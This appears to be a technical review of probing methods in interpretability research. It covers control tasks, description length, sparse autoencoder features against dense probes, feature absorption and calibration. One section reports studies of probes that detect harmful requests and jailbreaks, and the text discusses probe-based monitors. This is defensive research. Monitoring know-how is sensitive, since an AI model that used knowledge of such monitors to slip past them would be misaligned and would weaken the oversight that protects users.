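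Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then trained a second set of probes without any examples of the objects. For "horse", they collected horse-free images that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing a horse, and trained a new probe to distinguish these from other horse-free images. Across all 148 objects, the new probes detected the real object with 74% accuracy. The average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the similarity between the directions for "sink" and "toilet" was 0.44.

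This experiment alone can't establish the researchers' conclusion that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that merely accompany the object. The false positives are all images that score highly along the first probe's direction, so a new probe trained on them will tend to recover that direction, even if it does represent the object. Synthetic images optimised to match the probes' directions are more direct evidence, and for the car probe they seemed to show roads and vegetation. The directions were not arbitrary, though. Moving activations along the "dog" direction raised the model's predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, while an irrelevant direction should do so about half the time.

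Reducing capacity made at least one shortcut less common. Several probes for "building" relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps to detect sky. Far fewer did so when the researchers forced each probe to use the same weights at every position.

### Control tasks

Testing a probe on new examples can reveal that it has memorised its training examples, but not that it has memorised each word's usual tag. If a word is nearly always a noun, a probe that can identify the word can learn to tag it as a noun, and will usually be right on new text too. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise in this way, using activations from ELMo, an early language model, and English text labelled from a set of 45 part-of-speech tags.

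1. For each word in the vocabulary, draw a tag at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

A probe can learn random tags if each word always gets the same tag, but only by memorising the words. Shuffling the labels of individual tokens instead would not work, because every probe would score at chance on new text.

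| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large nonlinear probes did nearly as well on random ones. The most popular way to restrain such probes was dropout, which switches off random units during training. It made no useful difference, but cutting the hidden layer to 10 units did. Even the linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags, so linearity alone does not prevent memorisation.

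For a rare yes-or-no concept, selectivity needs a score other than accuracy, because a probe that never predicts the concept is highly accurate on both real and random labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses ROC-AUC instead. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) will succeed when transplanted into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting each state's position. One control therefore creates random labels by shuffling the real ones among states at the same position, so that a probe can learn only each position's success rate. All 50 probes trained on real labels in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

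*Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far in interpreting high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. High selectivity rules out a probe that could have learned random labels equally well, but a car probe that relies on roads would also do much better on real labels than on random ones.

Low selectivity is ambiguous too, because a probe can memorise only the words it can identify from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested three probing methods and found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially for all three when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. Selectivity therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against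 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between finding information in a representation and learning the task. For them, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the label T and the representation R:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R).

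H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the information the activations carry about the label. A probe's expected loss on new data can't be lower than H(T|R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) never overstates the information, apart from sampling error. A better probe gives a closer estimate, so "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" recommends using the best-performing one, however complex it is.

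Pimentel and colleagues degrade the representation instead of randomising the labels. They replace each activation vector with one that depends only on the word and measure how much information this loses. For part-of-speech tags, vectors from the language model BERT gave a higher information estimate than the word-only vectors in only five of eleven languages.

They acknowledge that, under their definition, BERT's activations contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself, because processing can't add information. Mutual information therefore can't show the benefit of the network's processing. The network may make the grammar easier to extract, but measuring how easy it is to extract requires limiting the probe or its training data.

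Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, use the same mathematics to defend the distinction. They write a probe's expected loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL,

where KL is the extra loss because the probe's probabilities differ from the true ones. A low loss can therefore come from an informative representation or from a probe that fits the true probabilities well. They also derive that random labels and degraded representations correct for this with the same error, apart from constant terms. However, the derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation. Random tags assigned by word break this assumption whenever the activations identify the word.

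Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the two criteria across more than 10,000 probe settings and found rank correlations of only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this strong agreement because the correlations between the accuracy and loss versions of each criterion were similar, but those were also below 0.2.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures a probe's accuracy and complexity together, as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

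Sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. In the worked example, sending all 100,000 labels using only the base rate takes about 8,080 bits. Using the feature as well, with probabilities of 0.75 on active tokens and 0.0040 on inactive ones, takes about 4,410. But the receiver also needs the probe. A rough rule counts half of log₂ N bits for each parameter, where N is the number of labels, or about 8 bits here. A single-feature probe then takes about 17 bits, plus 24 to name the feature if the researcher chose it from 16 million. A dense probe with 2,305 parameters takes about 19,000 bits, which is more than it takes to send the labels without any probe.

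Voita and Titov regard such direct codes for the weights as very inefficient for neural networks. One of their alternatives, the variational code, treats the weights as uncertain and charges less for those that need little precision. The other, the online code, never sends the weights at all:

1. Send the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
2. Sender and receiver each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
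3. Use the probe's probabilities to encode the next block, which is about as large as everything sent before it.
4. Repeat until all the labels have been sent.

If the probe needs many examples to learn the pattern, it predicts the early blocks badly and the code gets longer. Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's data, with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
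|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the real tags have the shorter code. On the other two layers, the accuracies differ by less than 8 percentage points, while the random tags take five to six times as many bits as the real ones. The variational code gives similar results. Code lengths also vary less than accuracy across ten probe settings, so researchers have less need to tune the probe's size by hand.

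*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) objects that description length depends on dataset size. If a probe learns quickly from one representation but eventually reaches a lower loss with another, the first may score better on a small dataset and the second on a large one. The paper proposes fixing a target loss and measuring how much data or code a probe needs to reach it. These measures can also show when there is too little data to judge, but they still depend on the probe and training method.

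### When one feature is not enough

A single-feature probe can hardly memorise anything, because one curve can't fit random labels for hundreds of words. A researcher who searched thousands of features for the best one should repeat that search in the control task. The probe's weakness is that it is too inflexible, since its curve must either rise or fall over the whole range of activation.

A probe on a single feature does badly when several features each cover part of a concept. Suppose three features each fire on a different 300 of the 1,000 concept tokens and on nothing else. Each has a P(c|f) of 1.00, but a probe on any one of them has an ROC-AUC of only 0.65, because it misses 700 concept tokens. A 3-sparse probe that uses all three features covers 900 of the tokens and reaches 0.95.

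A single-feature probe also fails if the concept occurs mainly at middle activations. In the earlier example of a neuron with a mean activation of 5 both with and without the concept, but standard deviations of 1 and 3, the probe returned 0.5 everywhere. Adding the square of the activation as a second input solves this. The log odds become

−0.444z² + 4.44z − 10.0,

which gives the correct probability at every activation. This costs one extra parameter and still uses only one feature.

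### Sparse and dense probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* whether probes on SAE features have an advantage when training conditions are difficult. They expected a small set of meaningful features to be a better starting point than thousands of raw activations. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks included spotting spam, false answers and ungrammatical sentences. Most experiments used the last token's activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

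For each task, they selected the k SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually with k = 16 or 128, and fitted a penalised logistic regression to them. They also applied five standard methods to the raw activations, including dense logistic regression and small neural networks. They chose the method with the highest validation ROC-AUC and recorded its test score, because choosing on the test data would have favoured the larger set of candidates. They then compared the results with and without SAE probes among the candidates.

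With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The four difficult settings gave these results:

| Setting | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful average gain from SAE probes at any size |
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positives, from 5% to 95%, with the same share in the test data | No meaningful average gain at any share |
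| Label noise | 11 shares of corrupted training labels, from 0% to 50%; a 128-feature probe against dense logistic regression | SAE probe worse on average |
| Covariate shift | 8 tasks with altered test text, such as translations, and 300 test examples each; one SAE probe against dense logistic regression | SAE probe often worse |

Label noise and covariate shift required direct comparisons because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. The main results for the first three settings also held on Llama-3.1-8B.

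One feature detected the phrase "living room" with a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 under covariate shift, when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French. The feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all. They also tried removing features that a language model judged irrelevant or misleading. Cutting the set from eight features to one raised the score by 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on another, far less than the drop caused by the shift.

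In ordinary conditions, a single feature's score varied a lot with the task. The best one scored 0.989 for places in Italy, 0.943 for basketball players, 0.830 for actors and 0.638 for questions about belief states. Low capacity did not prevent shortcuts. On one news-topic task, a feature scored 0.990, apparently by responding to the length of the text.

In one case, low capacity did seem to help. A single feature that fired on ungrammatical sentences often disagreed with the labels of CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. The majority verdict of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On examples with disputed labels, the single feature matched the models' verdict more often than a 128-feature probe did, and dense logistic regression matched it least often. The probes with more inputs may have learned some of the labelling errors. But over all the examples,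 the single feature and the two probes were about equally accurate, and the language models' verdicts may themselves be wrong.

The choice of baseline also affected the comparison. SAE probes on the last token beat dense probes on only 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6% in a sample of 60 datasets, but the figure fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues also let the dense probes combine information across tokens.

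### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the same kinds of probe on recognising harmful user requests. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training examples. The out-of-distribution test had 3,850 examples from different datasets. These included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data, and prompts that only looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of words in a harmful text.

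| Probe | Training and similar test data | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE feature | Failed to fit the training data | Generally worse than dense |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than dense |
| Dense | ROC-AUC 1.0 | ROC-AUC 0.999 |

Smith and colleagues had expected SAE probes to outperform dense probes out of distribution, but the SAE probes did worse. They thought a few meaningful features would capture harmful intent itself, while a dense probe would also pick up accidental differences between the training classes. Training the autoencoder further on chat data improved the SAE probes but closed only about half of the gap.

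The limit on the number of features was one cause. The autoencoder had also discarded information that mattered mainly for the new prompts. A dense probe has as many inputs when trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction as when trained on the activations themselves. Out of distribution, however, it scored 0.048 lower on the original autoencoder's reconstruction and 0.039 lower on the retrained one's. On data similar to the training set, it scored about 0.002 lower.

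The researchers suggest several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the autoencoder may not have learned the relevant concepts cleanly, or its features may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones. They could not determine which was responsible.

The dense probe also benefited from the SAE features. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the researchers noticed this because a feature for question marks separated the classes so well. They removed such differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the dense probe might have learned them and generalised less well.

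### Choosing the number of features

In *ESSI*, which selects SAE features in an image generator, the number of features comes from a comparison with a probe on all of them:

1. Rank the features by how much larger a share of the total activation they have in image regions showing the concept than in regions showing other concepts.
2. Fit a penalised logistic regression to all the features and record its accuracy on held-out images.
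3. Find the smallest k for which a probe on the top k features reaches 95% of that accuracy, up to a limit of 64.
4. If no k reaches the target, use the limit.

If the full probe is 90% accurate, for example, the target is 85.5%. A binary search finds k with about six fits instead of up to 64. It starts at k = 32, then moves to a smaller k if the probe reaches the target or a larger k if it doesn't.

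This search assumes that accuracy never falls as k grows. If 10 to 20 features met the target, 32 missed it and 50 met it again, the search would move up from 32 and never find the smaller set. *ESSI* records every k it tries so that researchers can check for such drops. Kantamneni and colleagues found that test scores rose steadily with k on almost all their datasets, which supports the assumption, although they worked with language models and measured ROC-AUC.

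The rule also depends on the ranking. If the top two features are near-copies, both count towards k although the second adds almost nothing. The rule finds the shortest adequate list from the top of the ranking, but a smaller set of other features might do as well. Smith and colleagues also tried choosing the features with a penalised regression, which can avoid such duplicates, but the results were generally similar to those from ranking by average difference.

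Accuracy is a poor target for rare concepts. In the worked example, always predicting that the concept is absent is 99% accurate, while the rule's threshold would be only 95% even with a perfect probe. The rule would therefore stop at one feature, even if that feature were unrelated to the concept. ROC-AUC or a balanced test set would avoid this.

Finally, the held-out images resemble the training images. In the harmful-intent experiments, about 20 features were enough on held-out data that resembled the training data, but the probe was clearly worse than a dense one on new datasets and jailbreaks. A researcher who expects the data to change should choose k on examples that differ from the training data in the ways they expect.

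## Where counting and probing disagree on the same feature

Counting and a single-feature probe can give different probabilities even when they use the same tokens, labels and feature. A small example with two activation strengths shows how.

### A graded example

Suppose the 800 active tokens in the worked example have an activation of either 1 or 3.

| Activation | Tokens | With the concept | Observed rate | Log odds |
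|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99,200 | 400 | 0.0040 | −5.51 |
| 1 | 400 | 220 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 400 | 380 | 0.95 | 2.94 |

Counting gives (220 + 380)/800 = 0.75. For an unpenalised probe, write p₀, p₁ and p₃ for the fitted probabilities at the three activations. The two conditions for the minimum of the loss become

99,200p₀ + 400p₁ + 400p₃ = 1,000

400p₁ + 1,200p₃ = 1,360.

The third requirement is that the log odds lie on a straight line, b + wz. Solving numerically gives b = −5.41 and w = 5.01, with these probabilities:

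| Activation | Observed rate | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0040 | 0.0044 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.9999 |

The fitted probabilities average 0.70 on active tokens, against 0.75 from counting. When the tokens are weighted by activation, the two averages must match, and both are 0.85, from (0.55 + 3 × 0.95)/4 for counting and (0.40 + 3 × 1.00)/4 for the fitted probabilities.

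The observed log odds rise by 5.71 between activations 0 and 1, but only by 1.37 per unit between 1 and 3. A line through the first two points would give log odds of 11.6 at activation 3, far above the observed 2.94. A line through the first and last points would give a probability of 0.06 at activation 1, where the observed rate is 0.55. The fitted line lies between these two, too low at activation 1 and too high at activation 3.

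Because of these errors, a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the probe's output exceeds 0.5 will raise no alarm on tokens with an activation of 1, although more than half of them carry the concept. At activation 3, the probe's output implies that about one alarm in 15,000 is false, but the true rate is one in 20. ROC-AUC would not reveal either error, because the probe still ranks the three activations correctly.

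### Bins and flexible curves

The simplest repair is to give the probe a separate on/off input for each range of activation. With one input for activation 1 and another for activation 3, an unpenalised fit returns the observed rates of 0.55 and 0.95, just as counting within each bin would, and their average is again 0.75. Narrow bins follow the curve more closely but contain fewer firings. With ten bins of 80 tokens each, an estimate of 0.55 would have a standard error of 0.056, compared with 0.025 for a bin of 400 tokens.

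A second option keeps the activation as an input and adds one on/off input that is 1 whenever the feature is active:

log odds = −5.51 + 4.34 × (active) + 1.37z.

The extra input lets the probability jump when the feature starts to fire, so the inactive tokens no longer determine the slope among the active ones. It also makes the fitted probabilities on active tokens sum to the number of active concept tokens. Their average therefore equals k/n for any distribution of activations, though the curve can still be wrong at particular activation strengths.

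Adding z² instead would also match all three rates exactly, with log odds of −5.51 + 7.16z − 1.45z². But this curve peaks at an activation of about 2.5 and then falls. At an activation of 5 it predicts a probability of 0.003, although nothing in the data at lower activations suggests a fall. Isotonic regression avoids this problem by fitting the best curve that never decreases, without assuming any other shape. It would be a poor choice for a neuron whose concept occurs mainly at mid-range activations. Whichever curve researchers choose, they should check on held-out tokens whether the extra flexibility helped.

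### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Curve shape is one of five common causes of disagreement between counting and probing. Refitting the probe on the same examples and labels, with the feature's on/off value as its only input and no penalty, narrows down the cause. If the examples include every combination of feature on or off and concept present or absent, the refitted probe's predicted probability for active examples must equal the proportion of them that have the concept.

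If that proportion is still not 0.75, the two methods used different samples or units. If it is 0.75, the disagreement comes from the curve, the penalty or the probe's original inputs. The following checks distinguish these causes.

| Cause | Check | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Curve shape | Compare fitted and observed rates at several activation strengths, on active tokens only | The gaps change sign or size along the range |
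| Penalty | Refit with no penalty, or one 100 times weaker | The probabilities on active tokens move |
| Sampling | Average the probe's output over the natural corpus | The average differs from the base rate |
| Different inputs | Refit using only the feature value that the count used | The disagreement shrinks or disappears |
| Different units | List the examples and labels behind each estimate | The rows do not match one to one |

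The calibration check for curve shape has to exclude inactive tokens. In the graded example, the average gap between fitted and observed rates is 0.10 on the 800 active tokens but only 0.0012 across all 100,000, because 99.2% of them are inactive and the probe's fitted rate for those is nearly correct.

The penalty accounts for only about one percentage point of the six-point disagreement. The average fitted probability on active tokens is 0.69 with scikit-learn's default penalty and 0.70 without it.

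Sampling has a much larger effect. A probe fitted to a balanced sample with the expected proportions would average about 0.29 over the natural corpus, where only 1% of tokens carry the concept. After the odds correction, its average on active tokens is 0.74, which appears to agree with the count only because two errors in opposite directions cancel. The corrected probabilities are 0.48 at activation 1 and 1.00 at activation 3, and checking only the average would miss these errors.

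When a probe and a count use different units, the probe can miss the feature entirely. Guo and colleagues compared what a probe implies about a feature with the effect of zeroing that feature in the model. Their probe reads only the final position of a prompt, while SAE features fire at few positions. In 213 of the 548 cases where zeroing the feature had a non-negligible effect, the feature never fired at the final position. A count over all positions would include its firings at earlier ones.

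When the probe is dense, the difference in inputs has two parts, which an intermediate probe can separate. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) does this for Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The task is to recognise secondary structure, the local folding patterns in a protein chain. At the output of the trunk, the part that runs before the model generates coordinates, a dense probe reached an F1 of 0.85 for helices and 0.82 for strands. The best single SAE feature reached 0.73 and 0.51.

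In the trunk, a probe on all the SAE features recovered about 97% of the dense probe's F1, so most of the gap between a single feature and the dense probe there exists because one feature doesn't capture the whole concept. In the diffusion module, which generates the coordinates, the probe on all the features recovered only about 82%, so more of the information is hard for a linear probe to recover from the SAE features.

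### When the feature is silent

A feature can be inactive on a token where a dense probe correctly detects the concept. Counting P(c|f) excludes that token because it only covers tokens where the feature is active. A single-feature probe includes the token but gives it the same probability as every other inactive token, 0.0044 in the graded example. The two methods can therefore agree even when both miss the concept on such tokens.

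Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied such cases using the first letter of a word, a concept whose correct labels are indisputable. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts in which several words are followed by their first letters, and took the activations at the last word, before the model named its letter. They trained a dense probe for each letter and found the SAE feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Choosing the feature with a one-feature probe gave nearly identical results. No SAE they tested performed as well as the dense probes.

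Feature 6510 appeared to detect words that start with S and had an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the dense probe could classify that word and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

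Setting feature 1085 to zero changed the model's answer far more than zeroing any other feature. When the researchers first removed the part of feature 1085 that pointed along the probe's direction, zeroing the rest no longer had a significant effect. Feature 1085, the feature for "short", was therefore supplying the first letter as well as the word. This is an example of what Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption.

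### Why absorption leaves P(c|f) high

Absorption happens because training rewards sparsity. Suppose a parent concept, such as starting with S, is present whenever a child concept, such as the word "short", is present. An autoencoder can use one feature for each concept, so that both fire on "short". It can also have the child's feature add both directions to the reconstruction, so that the parent's feature doesn't need to fire. The second option is sparser because it gives an equally good reconstruction with only one active feature.

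Chanin and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which the two directions are perpendicular and each concept has a strength of 1 when present. Let δ run from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. When both concepts are present, the parent's feature has an activation of 1 − δ and the child's has 1. The expected total activation, which the sparsity penalty charges for, is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

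where p₁₁ is the share of inputs with both concepts and p₁₀ the share with only the parent. The total falls as δ rises, while the reconstruction error stays at zero.

In the first simulation, the parent was present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always with the parent. Full absorption lowers the expected total from 0.30 to 0.25. The parent's feature then fires only on the 20% of inputs that have the parent alone. Its P(c|f) is still 1.00, because it never fires without the parent, but its coverage drops from 1.00 to 0.20/0.25 = 0.80.

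More generally, if other features absorb *a* of the *k* correct firings and the false firings stay the same, P(c|f) changes from *k*/*n* to (*k* − *a*)/(*n* − *a*). For a feature with few false firings, P(c|f) barely changes. Suppose a feature fires on 900 of 1,000 concept tokens and on 10 other tokens. If other features absorb 500 of the 900, P(c|f) falls from 0.99 to 0.98, while coverage falls from 0.90 to 0.40. Nearly all the examples that activate the feature would still be concept tokens, so labelling more of them would not reveal the drop in coverage.

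Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary, its feature activated at 0.22 when both concepts had a strength of 1, compared with 1.00 when the parent was present alone. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, the feature did not activate. Coverage then depends heavily on the threshold, since any threshold above 0.22 would discard the weak firings. These weak firings are all correct, so a low activation is not always weaker evidence for the concept.

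Feature splitting can look similar to absorption. In one autoencoder, two features split the concept "starts with L", one covering words with a capital L and the other words with a lowercase l. A probe on both features had an F1 about 0.08 higher than a probe on one, while each further feature added less than 0.01. Pooling the two features therefore recovers most of the coverage. With absorption, the missing cases may be scattered across many features for individual words, and adding one of those features to the probe helps very little.

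### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues measure absorption among the tokens that the dense probe correctly identifies as having a given letter. They count a token as absorbed if none of the main features for that letter activate and one other feature, aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the fraction of the correctly identified tokens that are absorbed.

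Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma 2 2B and some that the researchers trained for two other models. Rates were higher in wider autoencoders and in those with fewer active features. The measure undercounts absorption because it leaves out partial absorption and absorption spread across several features. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved the letter information to a later position, so removing features at the word's position has little effect.

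Autoencoders with a low L0, the number of active features per token, tended to have first-letter features with high P(c|f) and low coverage. As L0 increased, P(c|f) tended to fall and coverage to rise. A comparison based on P(c|f) alone would therefore favour the sparser autoencoders, even if their features missed most of the words starting with the relevant letter.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also finds that absorption increases with width and sparsity, but it adds another explanation for why a feature may fail to fire. In its ReLU autoencoders with an L0 below about 50, the main features fired on only 9–70% of a letter's tokens, and no other feature absorbed the rest. These autoencoders had no feature that represented the letter as a whole. Before attributing a feature's failure to fire to absorption, a researcher therefore has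 to find another active feature that carries the concept's direction.

Absorption rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different criteria. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* requires the absorbing feature to supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe direction, and does not test the feature's effect on the answer. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which extends the test from letters to families of concepts, reports two scores. Its full-absorption score uses the same 40% figure with a single absorbing feature, while the other score allows up to three.

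### A benchmark with known answers

For most concepts in a real network, nobody can check the labels against what the network represents. *SynthSAEBench* avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known directions, each standing for a concept. Some concepts are correlated and others form hierarchies. Because the program sets which concepts are present in each example, the labels contain no errors.

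Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several kinds of autoencoder with 4,096 features on these activations. They matched each feature to the concept with the most similar direction and counted the feature as active when its value was above zero. The best design was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested groups of features so that each group can reconstruct the input on its own. Its mean F1 peaked at about 0.88, while dense probes reached 0.974, with a mean precision of 0.980 and a mean recall of 0.968.

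The comparison favours the probes in some ways. Each probe had labels for its concept and a decision threshold chosen from 499 candidates to maximise F1 on separate validation data. The features had no labels and a fixed threshold of zero. The probes' average covers the 4,096 most frequent concepts, while the autoencoders' average covers all the features, whatever concept each one matched. The data are also linear by design, which suits both linear probes and autoencoders, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the autoencoders' failures here can't be blamed on nonlinear concepts.

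The gap of about 0.09 in F1 measures how much better the dense probes detect concepts, not an error in either method's probabilities. An F1 of 0.88 could come from a P(c|f) of 1.00 with a coverage of 0.79, or from a P(c|f) of 0.79 with a coverage of 1.00. In both cases, a count on enough examples would recover the correct P(c|f).

The probes' probabilities could still be wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained them with a loss that corrects for class imbalance, so the raw outputs would need the odds correction. Tuning the threshold produces good yes-or-no decisions but doesn't correct the probabilities.

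### Features and probes scored on the same masks

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on real images in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. They divided each image from the ADE20K dataset into a grid of 256 patches and took the activations of DINOv2, a vision model. People had already marked which pixels belonged to each of 150 classes, such as sky, wall and car. The researchers scored both SAE features and linear probes against these pixel labels.

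For each class, they took the highest F1 of any single feature and divided it by the probe's F1. They averaged this ratio over the classes where the probe's F1 was above 0.6. With about 16 active features per patch, the four standard autoencoders averaged between 50.5% and 57.5%, and the TopK design scored highest. The four autoencoders' activation maps often had holes inside an object or broke into disconnected pieces.

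Mencattini and colleagues attribute this partly to training that treats neighbouring patches as independent. Their alternative training method encourages some features to agree across neighbouring patches and others to pick up local detail. It raised the TopK ratio from 57.5% to 65.4%, but the share of activation variance the autoencoder reconstructed fell from 70.4% to 52.4%.

These ratios are even weaker evidence about P(c|f) than the scores in *SynthSAEBench*, because the feature scores use only images that contain the class. Suppose a feature fires on 100 car patches and 50 other patches in images with cars, and on 450 patches in images without them. Its precision in the car images is 0.67, but its P(c|f) over the whole dataset is 100/600 = 0.17. The score also comes from the best of 3,072 features, selected and scored on the same images, so luck may raise it slightly.

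### What to report

A reader can interpret P(c|f), and compare it with a probe's output, if the researcher records the following:

1. **Threshold.** State the value above which the feature counts as active, and give P(c|f) at one or more higher values. In the graded example, it is 0.75 above zero and 0.95 at activation 3.
2. **Unit.** Say whether each example is a token, a window, a passage or an image patch, and how the labels align with it.
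3. **Firings.** Give the number of active examples and the number of documents or images they come from.
4. **Base rate.** Measure it on the same corpus and in the same units.
5. **Sampling scheme.** Describe any balancing, class weights or selection by activation strength, and any correction applied afterwards.
6. **Held-out P(c|f) with an interval.** Use data that played no part in choosing the feature, threshold or label.
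7. **Coverage with an interval.** This requires labels on examples where the feature is inactive. For 600 of 1,000 independent concept tokens, it is 0.60, with a Wilson interval of 0.57–0.63. If a dense probe finds many of the missing cases, check which other features fire on them.
8. **Calibration of any probe.** On held-out active examples, compare the fitted probabilities with the observed rates in several ranges of activation. If the held-out data had the same counts as the graded example, the intervals for the observed rates would be 0.50–0.60 at activation 1 and 0.92–0.97 at activation 3. The probe's 0.40 and 1.00 fall outside both, so the researcher should report the binned rates or fit a more flexible curve.
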